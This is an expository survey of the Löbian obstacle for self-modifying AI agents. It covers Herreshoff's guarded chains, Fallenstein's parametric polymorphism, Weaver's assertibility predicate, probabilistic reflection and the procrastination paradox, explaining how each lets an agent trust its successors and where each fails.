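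How much harm this does depends on the goal. If the goal is that a simulated reservoir never overflows, the false theorem does no direct damage, since consistency alone keeps T₀ from proving a false statement of that kind. But suppose the goal is that someone eventually repairs the dam. The machine could write a program that looks for a contradiction in ZF and orders the repair when it finds one. T₀ proves that the search will succeed, so the machine may run the program and consider the job done. If ZF is consistent, nobody ever repairs the dam. (Agents of this kind can also each leave the repair to the next one, which people call the procrastination paradox.)

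Changing the guard doesn't remove the problem, because the same argument shows that for any checkable guard, T₀ proves that some number fails it. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* considers the guard "n does not code a proof in PA that PA is consistent" as a way to get a less embarrassing false theorem, but reports that it fails. With this guard, T₀ would prove that PA proves its own consistency and hence, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA is inconsistent. But T₀ also contains PA's soundness schema, so it proves that PA is consistent, and T₀ would therefore be inconsistent. To avoid this, the guard has to concern a theory so strong that T₀ can't prove it consistent.

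The unguarded idea also fails for truth predicates. Tarski showed how to give a language a series of truth predicates, each covering only sentences that use earlier ones. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries the reverse, with each predicate covering sentences that use later ones. The resulting theory implies the original endless list of soundness schemas, so it is also inconsistent.

### Chains of sound theories

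Some endless chains contain no false theorems, but a parent in such a chain can prove less about its successor. Paul Christiano and Fallenstein worked out the simplest example at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* defines each Tₙ as PA with one extra axiom: "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". Nearly the same proof as for Herreshoff's chain shows that these theories are consistent, so their extra axioms are true and the theories are sound. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already built a chain of this kind.

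The argument that T₀ refutes Z doesn't work here. Its second step assumes that if Tₙ₊₁ proves "ZF is inconsistent", then ZF is inconsistent. But "ZF is inconsistent" asserts that a search for a contradiction will succeed, and a consistent theory can prove a false sentence of this type.

Consistency is enough for goals of the form "never do X", which was already the idea behind the loosened rule that lets a machine assume its own theory is consistent. That rule allowed one generation of successors, but here the chain never ends. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", provided a finite calculation could settle whether the world still exists at a given time.

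Each successor still loses the proof that its own theory is consistent. But logicians often rate a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which indicates roughly how far into the ordinals the theory can justify induction. For PA it is ε₀. Along this chain the ordinal never rises, and it can't fall infinitely often, for the same reason that the ordinary chain had to end. So from some theory onward it stays the same. Fallenstein conjectured that all these theories have PA's ordinal, in which case it never falls.

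However, the minimum logical strength is lower in this chain than in Herreshoff's. PA can't prove that all Goodstein sequences end, no matter how many true "never" statements are added to it. A machine in this chain would therefore have to reject the harmless program unless its designers started from something stronger than PA.

In 2021, Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh ruled out any chain of sound theories that passes on the whole soundness schema. They proved that no computable list of 2-consistent theories exists in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. 2-consistency is the next step up from 1-consistency. A theory is 2-consistent if, whenever it proves that some checkable condition will hold permanently from some moment on (for example, that from some day on the reservoir never overflows), the condition really does. Łełyk and Walsh extend this result.

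The proof follows the pattern of the earlier two. We assume in some weak theory that such a list exists. The first theory on the list is 2-consistent, so it stays consistent when we add the true facts about how the rest of the list is arranged. With these facts, it proves that the rest is another list of the same kind, so the assumption that such lists exist is consistent. The weak theory with this assumption has then proved its own consistency, which is impossible.

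A sound theory is always 2-consistent, and anything that proves a theory's full soundness schema also proves it 2-consistent. No computable chain of 2-consistent theories has each theory proving the next one 2-consistent, so a computable chain that passes on the whole schema must contain false theorems somewhere. In Herreshoff's chain, earlier theories prove everything that later ones do, so every theory in it has false theorems. Computable chains of 1-consistent theories do exist in which each theory proves the next one 1-consistent. A parent can therefore have an endless line of successors and accept their claims that a given computation will halt, with every theory in the line being reliable about such claims.

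Łełyk and Walsh also found lists of 2-consistent theories with the property the theorem rules out, but no computer could generate these lists, so a machine that has to give its successor an actual set of axioms could not use them. Whether such lists exist for a given degree of complexity depends on how one writes a list in arithmetic.

### One theory and an unspecified number

Fallenstein's other construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every machine in the chain the same theory. It takes its name from programming, where the phrase describes code that works the same way for any type of data. The theory, Tκ, adds to PA a symbol κ for a natural number whose value the axioms leave open. For each formula φ(x), which may mention κ, it has the axiom:

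*If κ > 0, then for every number x, if Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.*

This is almost the theory's own soundness schema, which Löb's theorem forbids. The lowered κ and the condition κ > 0 make the difference. All the theorems of Tκ are true whichever number κ stands for, and we can prove this by induction on that number:

- **κ = 0.** The condition κ > 0 fails, so the extra axioms hold trivially. The other axioms are those of PA, which are true.
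- **From n to n + 1.** Suppose that every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. The extra axiom requires that if Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. Here κ − 1 is n, and φ is true for n by the supposition. Whether Tκ proves φ doesn't depend on the value of κ, since a proof is just a string of symbols.

To see how a machine uses this, let Safe(t, m) mean that the reservoir doesn't overflow at any minute from t to t + m. A machine that acts at minute t needs a proof in Tκ that its action will make Safe(t, κ) true. At minute 0, the parent considers building a successor that takes over at minute 1 and follows the same rule. Assume the parent knows that the successor will find some action the rule allows. The parent reasons as follows:

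1. If the successor does b, then Tκ proves "if the successor does b, then Safe(1, κ)".
2. If κ > 0, the axiom turns this into "if the successor does b, then Safe(1, κ − 1)".
3. So if κ > 0, the reservoir doesn't overflow from minute 1 to minute κ.
4. It doesn't overflow at minute 0 either, which the parent can check directly. So Safe(0, κ).
5. If κ = 0, then Safe(0, κ) is only about minute 0, and the parent has checked that.

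Either way, the parent has its proof and may build the successor. The axiom shortens the successor's guarantee by one minute, but the successor starts one minute later than the parent, so the parent's guarantee still covers all κ minutes. At minute 1, the successor can approve a third machine by the same reasoning. No logical strength is lost along the chain, because all the machines have the same theory and the same rule.

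Someone outside the system who accepts the proof by induction can read κ as a million and conclude that the reservoir is safe for a million minutes. The same reading works for any other number, so the reservoir never overflows. The machines can't reach this conclusion themselves, because Tκ can't prove even that κ > 0 without being inconsistent. If it did prove this, the condition would drop out of the axiom. Tκ could then take φ to be 0 = 1, which doesn't mention κ, and prove its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. A designer could add κ > 0 to the first machine's theory alone, but its successors would have to do without it, which would be another loss of logical strength.

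So the machine can prove that the reservoir is safe for κ minutes, but it can't determine how long that is. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* calls κ the "number of ineffable mystery" and expresses doubt that κ would represent anything to the machine, or that a rational agent could be said to believe Tκ.

Using Tκ also limits a machine's logical strength, even though no successor loses a theorem. Any structure that satisfies PA also satisfies Tκ if κ is 0, so Tκ proves a sentence that doesn't mention κ only if PA already proves it. The machine can prove "if κ > 0, then all Goodstein sequences end", but it can't remove the condition. Herreshoff's machines can prove the unconditional statement, though their theory also proves that ZF is inconsistent. The designers of a Tκ machine could replace PA with a stronger theory that is true of the natural numbers, and the machine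 and all its successors would then have that theory's theorems.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver leaves the soundness schema alone and changes what a machine needs to establish before it acts. The system adds to a theory S, such as PA, a predicate for "assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, meaning a convincing argument of any kind and not necessarily a proof in a particular formal system. The predicate may apply to sentences that contain it. Its main axioms are:

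- If φ, then φ is assertible. Weaver calls this capture.
- "φ and ψ" is assertible exactly when both halves are, and "φ or ψ" exactly when at least one half is.
- "Every n has property φ" is assertible exactly when "n has property φ" is assertible for each n.
- If "if φ then ψ" and φ are both assertible, so is ψ.

The system leaves out the reverse of capture, "if φ is assertible, then φ". Weaver rejects it because accepting it would mean affirming every justification at once, including any that rely on the principle itself. The system also leaves out the law that either φ is assertible or it isn't.

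The omissions matter for a sentence L that says "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L isn't assertible, but capture implies that it is, so L is false. Ordinary logic would then conclude that L is assertible, but that step needs the missing law, so the argument stops harmlessly. Adding the reverse of capture would make the system inconsistent, and adding the missing law would let it prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

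Another axiom states that all the axioms so far are assertible, and by capture this axiom is assertible too. Every axiom used in a proof is then assertible, and every rule leads from assertible sentences to assertible ones, so the system can prove, in a single sentence, that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each number, it can prove that the number isn't the code of a proof of 0 = 1, so each of these statements is assertible, and hence so is the general one. PA couldn't take that last step from the individual statements to the general one. The
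 step doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem here because the system has proved only that its consistency is assertible, not that it is consistent.

The predicate "assertible" has some content, because Weaver shows that if S is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The proof builds a set in stages, starting with the false sentences of arithmetic and adding "φ is assertible" at the stage after φ, and shows that the set contains no theorems. Consistency of S wouldn't be enough. If S is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. So the predicate is only as reliable as S, and the machine has to leave it to its designers to judge whether S is reliable.

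For ordinary actions, Weaver adds the box rule: whenever a sentence would permit an action, the statement that the sentence is assertible permits it too. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine can therefore infer from the sentence's provability that it is assertible, and act without fetching the proof. The machine may also act when it has proved "A or A is provable" but neither half, because A is assertible either way, by capture if A holds and by the same inference as before if A is provable.

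A rule that ignored the word "provable" could lead to false conclusions. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both places gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. The box rule doesn't permit this, because "assertible" can't be removed from inside an if-statement.

The same restriction causes trouble when a machine hands its decisions to a successor. Suppose each machine may act once it has proved "if I do this, it is assertible that the goal comes about". The parent can reason that if the successor does b, the system proves "if the successor does b, the goal is assertible", so this conditional is assertible. By capture, it is also assertible that the successor does b. So it is assertible that the goal is assertible. The parent needed to show only that the goal is assertible, without the extra layer. The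 box rule can't remove that layer because it is inside a conditional.

A parent that accepted seven layers could approve a successor that accepted six, but as in the ordinary chain, each successor would accept one layer fewer until none were left. Weaver therefore introduces an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The first machine may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ layers deep. The second must prove the same for κ₂ layers, and the third for κ₃. When the second machine acts, the first can conclude that the goal is assertible κ₂ + 1 layers deep, which equals κ₁, the depth its own rule requires.

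No ordinary numbers satisfy all these axioms, since they would have to decrease forever. But any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and any finite number of them can be satisfied. For example, setting κ₁ to 100, κ₂ to 99 and so on down to κ₁₀₁, which is 0, satisfies the first hundred. So the axioms add no contradiction, provided κ₁ is never given a specific value. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number, and assumes without proof that the earlier theorems about assertibility carry over to the enlarged system.

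Weaver also mentions an easier solution, in which the second machine serves only as a theorem-proving assistant and cannot act. The box rule is then enough. For a machine that changes itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. That restriction would not help at the reservoir, where the successor has to operate the gates.

### Which demands does each construction meet?

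In the table, "the guarded chain" is Herreshoff's, in its original form with the full soundness schema.

| Demand | The guarded chain | Parametric polymorphism | Assertibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite tiling | Yes. Each theory is weaker than the last, but all include PA+1, PA+2 and so on | Yes, with the same theory throughout | Yes, using the constants κ₁, κ₂ and so on |
| Coherent quantified belief | Only when the proofs are in the next theory or a later one | Only if κ > 0, and with κ − 1 in place of κ | The general statement is assertible, which is enough for ordinary actions |
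| Reflective trust | Not for proofs in the machine's own theory | Only if κ > 0, and with κ − 1 in place of κ | Yes, for ordinary actions |
| Naturalistic trust | Only if the other machine uses a later theory | Only if κ > 0, and with κ − 1 in place of κ | Yes, for ordinary actions |

The first row shows that Löb's theorem doesn't force a line of approved successors to end. Each construction keeps the line going by withholding some information from the machine. Herreshoff's machine can't prove that every number passes the guard, Fallenstein's can't prove the value of κ, and in Weaver's system the number of layers has no definite value. We can see from outside the system that the trust won't run out, but if the machine could prove this, its theory would be inconsistent.

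None of the three is recommended as a design to build. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* describes the first two as technical victories but not as realistic ways for an agent to reason. It still treats them as a cause for hope, because they show that a machine can approve an unending line of successors. Weaver finds them clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor". Weaver admits that the assertibility version has it too, and suspects that any solution will unless someone changes the problem.

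## Can probabilities take the place of a soundness proof?

The problem changes if the parent doesn't need certainty. A parent that can't prove its successor's conclusions true might still give each of them a probability of 99 percent, and people rarely have better grounds for trusting anyone. But a parent that judges a successor built like itself has to reason about its own probabilities. A system that can refer to its own probabilities can form sentences much like "this sentence is false", which is known to produce a contradiction when a system tries to define truth for its own sentences.

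### Tarski's theorem

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can define truth for its own language. Such a definition would be a formula True(x) for which the theory proves, for every sentence φ,

True(φ) ↔ φ

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G, the liar sentence, that the theory proves equivalent to "G is not true". The theory would also prove True(G) ↔ G, so G would be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction.

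PA can still define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. *Nonstandard Models of Arithmetic*, a series of blog posts about PA, explains why these partial definitions don't combine into a full one. A formula that defines truth for more complex sentences needs more quantifiers (phrases such as "for every number").

A theory could repeat the argument that convinces people of its soundness if it had a full truth predicate, but Tarski's theorem rules out such a predicate.

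### Probabilities that refer to themselves

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a system can describe its own probabilities much better than a theory can describe its own truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

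The probabilistic approach starts with an ordinary theory, such as set theory, and adds a symbol P to its language. P(φ) is the probability that the system assigns to the sentence φ, which may itself contain P. The probabilities must be coherent, which means they behave as if the system were unsure which complete description of the mathematical world is right and had spread probability over the candidates. The probability of a sentence is then the total probability of the descriptions in which it holds. Every description satisfies the theory's axioms, so every theorem has probability 1.

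The probabilities must also satisfy the reflection principle:

*For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.*

If the system gives a conjecture a probability of 0.6, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and also between 0.5999 and 0.6001. It doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.6.

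The inequalities have to be strict. In the comments on *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a blog post that explains the paper, a reader questioned a version that began with a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. That version fails because any theorem has probability 1. If we set both a and b to 1, the system would have to be certain that the theorem's probability is both above 1 and below 1.

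### The sentence "you assign me probability below 0.3"

The diagonal lemma now gives a sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3". There are three cases:

- **P(G) is below 0.3.** By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(G) is below 0.3. That is what G asserts, so P(G) = 1, which isn't below 0.3.
- **P(G) is above 0.3.** The system is certain of this too, and therefore certain that G is false. So P(G) = 0, which isn't above 0.3.
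- **P(G) is exactly 0.3.** The system is certain that P(G) lies in any open interval around 0.3, such as 0.299 to 0.301. None of these intervals settles whether P(G) is slightly below 0.3, so none of them settles G, and the system can go on giving it a probability of 0.3.

Only the third case is possible. If the principle allowed closed intervals, the system would be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.3. It would conclude that G is false and give it a probability of 0, so the third case would fail too.

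The system ends up assigning probability 1 to P(G) being within any given margin of 0.3, however small. Yet it assigns probability 0.3 to the claim that P(G) is below 0.3, which would mean the two differ. In the descriptions where this claim holds, the difference is smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n. Those descriptions contain extra "infinite" numbers, as do the structures that show PA can't prove its own consistency.

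Another approach gives up precise probabilities for sentences like G. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, some self-referential sentences have only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1.

### Existence without an algorithm

Christiano and his coauthors use a fixed-point theorem to show that probabilities satisfying the reflection principle exist. For any coherent assignment of probabilities P, a coherent assignment Q is an accurate report on P if Q assigns probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever this is true of P. Every P has at least one accurate report, because the symbol for P in the language can stand for P's actual values. The theorem shows that some assignment is an accurate report on itself, and such an assignment satisfies the reflection principle.

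G shows how such an assignment can arise. If P(G) is below 0.3, every accurate report on P gives G a probability of 1. If P(G) is above 0.3, every accurate report gives it 0. If P(G) is exactly 0.3, an accurate report may give G any probability from 0 to 1, so 0.3 is the only value of P(G) that an accurate report can match.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, does this for all sentences at once. It has three main requirements:

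1. The coherent assignments form a convex and compact set. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. Compact means, roughly, that no sequence of members can drift toward something outside the set.
2. The accurate reports on any given P are also convex, and there is at least one.
3. If assignments P₁, P₂, … approach P, and accurate reports on them approach Q, then Q is an accurate report on P.

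The third requirement holds because the inequalities are strict. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) from some n onward. The reports on those assignments then give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", and so does Q.

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no method for finding it. In fact, no algorithm can compute a coherent assignment over arithmetic, even one that ignores the reflection principle. Suppose a program could compute every P(φ) to any precision. We could go through all the sentences of arithmetic, adding either the sentence or its negation to a list so that the conjunction of everything on the list always has probability above zero. At least one of the two choices always works, and the program could find it by computing the probabilities more and more precisely. This procedure would decide every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting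 PA, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as Rosser strengthened it, rules out.

A real machine therefore has to use an approximation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes one such algorithm. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the algorithm estimates its own probabilities with ever smaller error.

### Does this let a parent trust its successor?

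Suppose the parent and successor both use P, and the successor acts only when P gives its action more than a 95 percent chance of success. The parent would like to conclude that the successor's actions will probably succeed.

The reflection principle supports one step of this kind. If the parent is certain that P(φ) is above 0.95, then P(φ) is at least 0.95, because otherwise the parent would be certain that it was lower. But PA supports a similar step, since if PA is sound and proves that a sentence is provable, then the sentence is provable. The obstacle concerns conclusions that the successor hasn't reached yet, for which the parent needs a general rule of the form "if P gives φ a high probability, then φ is probably true".

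G is a counterexample to that rule. G is the claim that P(G) is below 0.3, so if the system learned that P(G) is at least 0.3, it would become certain that G is false. Such sentences may never matter for a reservoir, but because of them the parent can't accept the rule for every sentence.

The system also can't believe that it satisfies the reflection principle. Let R be the sentence "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle", and suppose the system gives R a probability of only 1 percent. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(H) < 0.995". The argument about G, with 0.995 in place of 0.3, shows that P(H) is exactly 0.995. The system can carry out the same argument, so it can prove that if R holds, P(H) is exactly 0.995 and H is therefore false. Since R has a probability of 1 percent, P(H) can be at most 0.99, which contradicts the earlier result that it is 0.995.

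The same argument works for any positive probability, so a system that satisfies the reflection principle must give probability 0 to the claim that it does. This is in one way worse than PA's position, because PA leaves its own soundness undecided, while this system gives probability 1 to a false statement about itself.

Probabilistic reflection thus lets a system know its particular probabilities accurately but gives it no general reason to trust them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss the idea in their tiling paper but have no working agent based on it.

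### The procrastination paradox

Later work found that even this limited form of self-trust can lead an agent to make very bad decisions. The example comes from Yudkowsky, who first used it to show a problem with agents that act on proofs.

An agent's goal is that someone presses a certain button, and it doesn't matter when. Every minute, the agent either presses the button or waits. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice a minute later. It may wait only if it has established that a later version of itself will press the button. It reasons as follows:

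1. If the agent waits, its next version will either press the button or establish that a still later version will press it.
2. Whatever the next version establishes is true.
3. Either way, some later version presses the button.
4. So the agent may wait.

The next version reasons the same way, and so does every version after it. They all wait, and nobody ever presses the button.

Line 2 is the soundness schema again. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't prove this schema, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. They warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

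Herreshoff's guarded chain does bring back the procrastination paradox. If the agent at minute n reasons in Tₙ, it has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, so it can prove line 2 and wait. Every theory in the chain then proves that someone will press the button, but no one ever does.

Fallenstein and Soares report that Christiano's probabilistic system has the paradox "in almost the same form as proof-based systems", which they credit to Fallenstein's 2014 paper *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*. To see how this can happen, let Bₙ be the sentence "agent n or some later agent presses the button". Suppose agent n waits if P(Bₙ₊₁) is at least 0.99, and otherwise presses.

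- If P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 0.99, the reflection principle makes the system certain of this. It is then certain that agent n presses, so P(Bₙ) = 1.
- If P(Bₙ₊₁) is at least 0.99, then P(Bₙ) is too, because Bₙ follows from Bₙ₊₁.

So P(Bₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n. Every agent therefore waits, while the system remains at least 99 percent confident that one of them will press the button. If its confidence is above 0.99, it is also certain, for each agent we could name, that the agent waits. Coherence allows this because, in the descriptions with extra "infinite" numbers, the agent that finally presses can have one of those numbers.

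The same thing happens with reflective oracles, which researchers derived from Christiano's logic. These are idealized devices that answer questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the same oracle. They may answer at random in borderline cases. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an agent must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. To be consistent, the oracle's answers must make it certain at every stage that the current agent or a later one will press. But the answers don't require any particular agent to press, so they can all wait.

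### Which kinds of self-trust does the paradox defeat?

The argument needs an endless line of agents, because a last agent would have no later agent to rely on and would have to press the button. A commenter on the reflective-oracles post compared the argument to an induction with no base case. Each agent shows that the button is safe to leave if a later agent can deal with it, but none shows that any agent ever presses it.

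Another commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously because many ways of reasoning fail when an agent can wait forever. The reply was that people can see immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A model of reasoning that doesn't capture this is incomplete, and it would be good to know what is missing before relying on the model elsewhere. This seems a fair reason to study the paradox, but not a reason to expect machines with deadlines to fall into it.

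Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference. Suppose pressing the button at once is worth 1, and the value falls by 1 percent for each minute of delay. A system that was certain the first thousand agents would wait would expect less than 0.00005 from waiting, so it would do better to press now. Someone in the same discussion doubted that every goal should work like this, because there would then be some length of time after which a wonderful human civilization could die out and still be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

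For goals that do discount the future, Fallenstein and Soares show that proof-based agents can trust an endless line of successors. Suppose an agent's payoff at each step is between 0 and 1, and the weights on the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The payoffs after the tenth step can then add at most 1/1,024 to the total. The claim "this plan earns at least as much as the default" becomes a claim about all pairs of numbers T and T′:

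*The plan's first T payoffs, plus the most that its later payoffs could add, come to at least the default's first T′ payoffs.*

If the claim is false, a finite calculation will show it, so Fallenstein's endless chain of sound theories is enough.

The paradox therefore defeats an agent's trust that "this will happen eventually" when that trust extends down an endless line of agents who are free to keep waiting. It doesn't defeat trust about what will never happen, or about discounted payoffs. Parametric polymorphism also avoids the paradox if the goal is for someone to press the button within κ minutes, because an agent can't rule out that κ is 0 and so has to press immediately. The computable chains of 1-consistent theories are a more surprising exception. Those theories prove no false claims that a calculation will finish, so agents that use them with limited search time can't all find a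 proof that waiting is safe, and some run out of time and press the button.

### When a good bet becomes a bad one

Probabilities cause another problem for an agent that maximizes expected utility, even if its future is finite. A proof from true axioms stays correct whatever else the agent learns. If the agent has proved that opening gate 3 will prevent a flood, it doesn't matter that a malicious program suggested opening it. A probability depends on the available evidence, which can include who made the suggestion.

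Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate this with a coin toss. An agent accepts any bet whose expected value is above $20. An untrusted proposer offers it a bet that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails. These payoffs average $30, so the agent accepts. The draft of the tiling paper gives the expected value as $25, which is also above the threshold.

But the proposer has seen the coin and offers the bet only when it has landed tails. The agent gets $10 every time it accepts, even though it has calculated the odds of a fair coin correctly. If it gets $20 whenever it doesn't bet, it averages $15 over many tosses, because it gets $10 on tails and $20 on heads, when there is no offer. It would have received $20 every time if it had ignored the proposer.

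A successor that had seen the coin and shared the agent's goal would take the bet on heads and refuse it on tails, averaging $35. The loss therefore comes from letting the proposer decide which bets the agent considers, not from the extra information itself. So a parent can know that its successor will accept only bets with an expected value above $20, and will calculate every expected value correctly, and still be unable to conclude that the successor will average more than $20.

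The agent could protect itself by treating the offer as evidence. If it knows that the proposer makes offers only on tails, it should value the bet at $10 and refuse. But to do this in general, it has to know something about how the proposer chooses. An agent with a trusted checker didn't need to know this, so its designers could use any program as the proposer.

Giving the agent and the proposer the same view of the world doesn't solve the problem either. The bet could depend on whether some distant digit of π is even. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit might reasonably treat it like a coin toss, while a faster proposer could calculate it and offer the bet only when the agent will lose. Fallenstein and Soares's agent avoids this because its suggester must prove that the action is at least as good as the default, and a proof about this bet would have to establish whether the digit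 is even. An agent could also refuse every bet that might pay less than $20. Either rule would protect the agent from any proposer, but both require certainty, so neither lets probabilities replace proof.

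## Can an agent reasonably trust a successor it cannot prove sound?

Almost everyone who uses PA trusts it without a proof in PA that its theorems are true. An agent could trust its own theory in the same way and extend that trust to a successor. It might adopt soundness as a new axiom, or learn from experience that its later judgments tend to be good. Its designers might also assume that it regards its own decisions as good. None of this supplies the missing proof, so the trust needs some other justification.

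### Adding soundness as an axiom

The chain from PA+3 to PA ran downward because each successor had to use a theory that its parent could prove sound. An agent can also move up from PA to PA+1, PA+2 and beyond by adding soundness axioms. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939, and Solomon Feferman extended the work in 1962. If PA is sound, so are PA+1, PA+2 and PA+3. Someone who believes that PA is sound therefore has a good reason to add these axioms.

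Turing found that climbing to stronger theories can seem to give knowledge without effort. Suppose every number has a certain property, which a calculation can check for any given number, but nobody has proved that they all have it. A program lists the axioms of PA along with some extra ones. At step n, it checks the numbers up to n. If they all have the property, it adds the axioms of PA+n. If it finds an exception, it adds the sentence "the theory that this program lists is consistent".

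Every number has the property, so the program lists only the axioms of PA+1, PA+2 and so on. These axioms form a theory, L. Adding the axiom "L is consistent", which is a small part of L's soundness schema, gives a new theory that can prove that every number has the property. If there were an exception, L would contain its own consistency as an axiom, and would therefore be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. This contradicts the added axiom, so there is no exception.

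Adding "L is consistent" as an axiom is safe only if L is in fact consistent, which is what we wanted to know. Feferman showed that longer sequences of theories, with stronger soundness axioms, can prove every true sentence of arithmetic, but each of those axioms is likewise safe only if the theory it describes is sound. An agent therefore needs an independent reason to trust a theory before adding a soundness axiom for it.

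### Does accepting a theory commit you to its soundness?

According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a theory already has that reason, because accepting the theory commits them to its soundness. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive a version of the thesis from two principles that look much weaker:

- **Invariance.** If an efficient procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof of the same sentence in another, then accepting the second theory brings all the commitments of the first. (A very weak theory must be able to verify that the procedure works.)
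- **Reflection.** If a very weak theory can show that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then accepting that theory commits you to "φ(n) for every n".

To see how they combine, recall that for any particular number n, PA can prove "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". Add all these sentences to PA as axioms. The new theory proves nothing that PA didn't, and an efficient procedure can replace each new axiom with its proof in PA. By invariance, anyone who accepts PA has all the commitments of the new theory. By reflection, these include the general statement "for every n, if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". That is the member of PA's soundness schema for φ. (Their proof covers the stronger form of the schema, in which φ may contain a variable.)

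For a theory like PA, neither principle adds anything by itself. PA can prove every instance of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" but can't prove the general statement. Invariance lets a person turn the instances into axioms, and the reflection principle lets them infer the general statement once the instances are axioms. Someone who doubts that PA is sound could reasonably reject the combination.

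The result also depends on the language. When Łełyk and Nicolai apply similar principles to set theory, in a language with a name for every set, the principles yield no commitments beyond the original theory. They take this as a reason to generalize the principles differently.

The philosopher Walter Dean criticized the thesis in 2015, arguing that some people accept a theory for reasons that don't extend to its soundness. Finitists, for example, accept only reasoning that doesn't treat the infinite as a completed whole. William Tait argued that primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, captures exactly what they can accept. But adding the stronger form of that theory's soundness schema gives all of PA. If the thesis were right, finitists would be committed to mathematics they set out to avoid.

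Dean's objection seems strong only against the claim that everyone is committed. Most people accept PA because they think its axioms are true, so they can hardly deny that its theorems are true too.

But being committed to a theory's soundness is not evidence that the theory is sound. Suppose we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. The resulting theory is consistent if PA is, but because it contains PA, it also proves its own inconsistency. Its soundness schema implies that it is consistent, so someone who accepted the theory and then added the schema, as the commitment requires, would go from a consistent theory to an inconsistent one. Adding the schema is safe if the starting theory is sound, but consistency is not enough.

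An agent that adds its theory's soundness schema still can't approve a successor that uses the new, stronger theory. Suppose the agent may always add the soundness schema of whatever theory it currently uses. A successor of the same design could do the same, so the agent would have to show that every theory the successor might reach this way is sound. Łełyk and Nicolai show that commitments can themselves create commitments, and that this process covers every level of added soundness below the ordinal ω² (ω repeated ω times). They conjecture that it reaches at least ω^ω. But however far it goes, the soundness of the whole collection of theories is a further statement.

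### Does trust need a proof at all?

One writer in an online dispute argued that there was never an obstacle. An agent that acts on proofs in a theory L must already treat L's theorems as true, or it would have no reason to act on them. This attitude concerns how L's sentences relate to the world, which L can't express, so it isn't a theorem of L. An agent with this attitude should extend it to every proof in L, whoever finds the proof. The agent can therefore use a successor's proofs without proving that L is sound.

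A critic agreed that L can't express its own relation to the world but asked how believing L is sound would change what the agent does. If the belief affects the agent's actions, then in practice the agent reasons in a stronger theory, L plus the claim that L is sound. It can then trust a successor that uses L, but not one that also shares its belief. If the belief covers the stronger theory too, Löb's theorem makes the agent inconsistent. If the belief has no effect on its actions, the agent still can't hand over control to a successor.

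The first writer replied that the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L, and that whether it will then act as promised is a separate problem. The critic thought this conceded the point, since to trust a machine is to rely on it to do something important. The first writer also objected that a definition of trust must be bad if an agent can't trust itself under it. The critic saw this inability as a fault in the agents.

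The critic has the stronger argument, though the first writer is right about assistants. If the successor only reports proofs, as in Weaver's case of a machine that may think but not act, a general willingness to accept proofs in L is enough. It is not enough at the reservoir, where the successor has to open floodgates based on proofs that the parent will never see.

Designers could still write trust in successors into the agent's rule for acting. The rule might allow the agent to build any machine that acts only on proofs in L or builds machines under the same rule. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, and if L is sound, no machine in the line will act on a proof of something false. But the designers would have supplied the trust. The rule would also allow every machine to build another and leave the work to it, so the procrastination paradox would return.

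### Weaker axioms for belief

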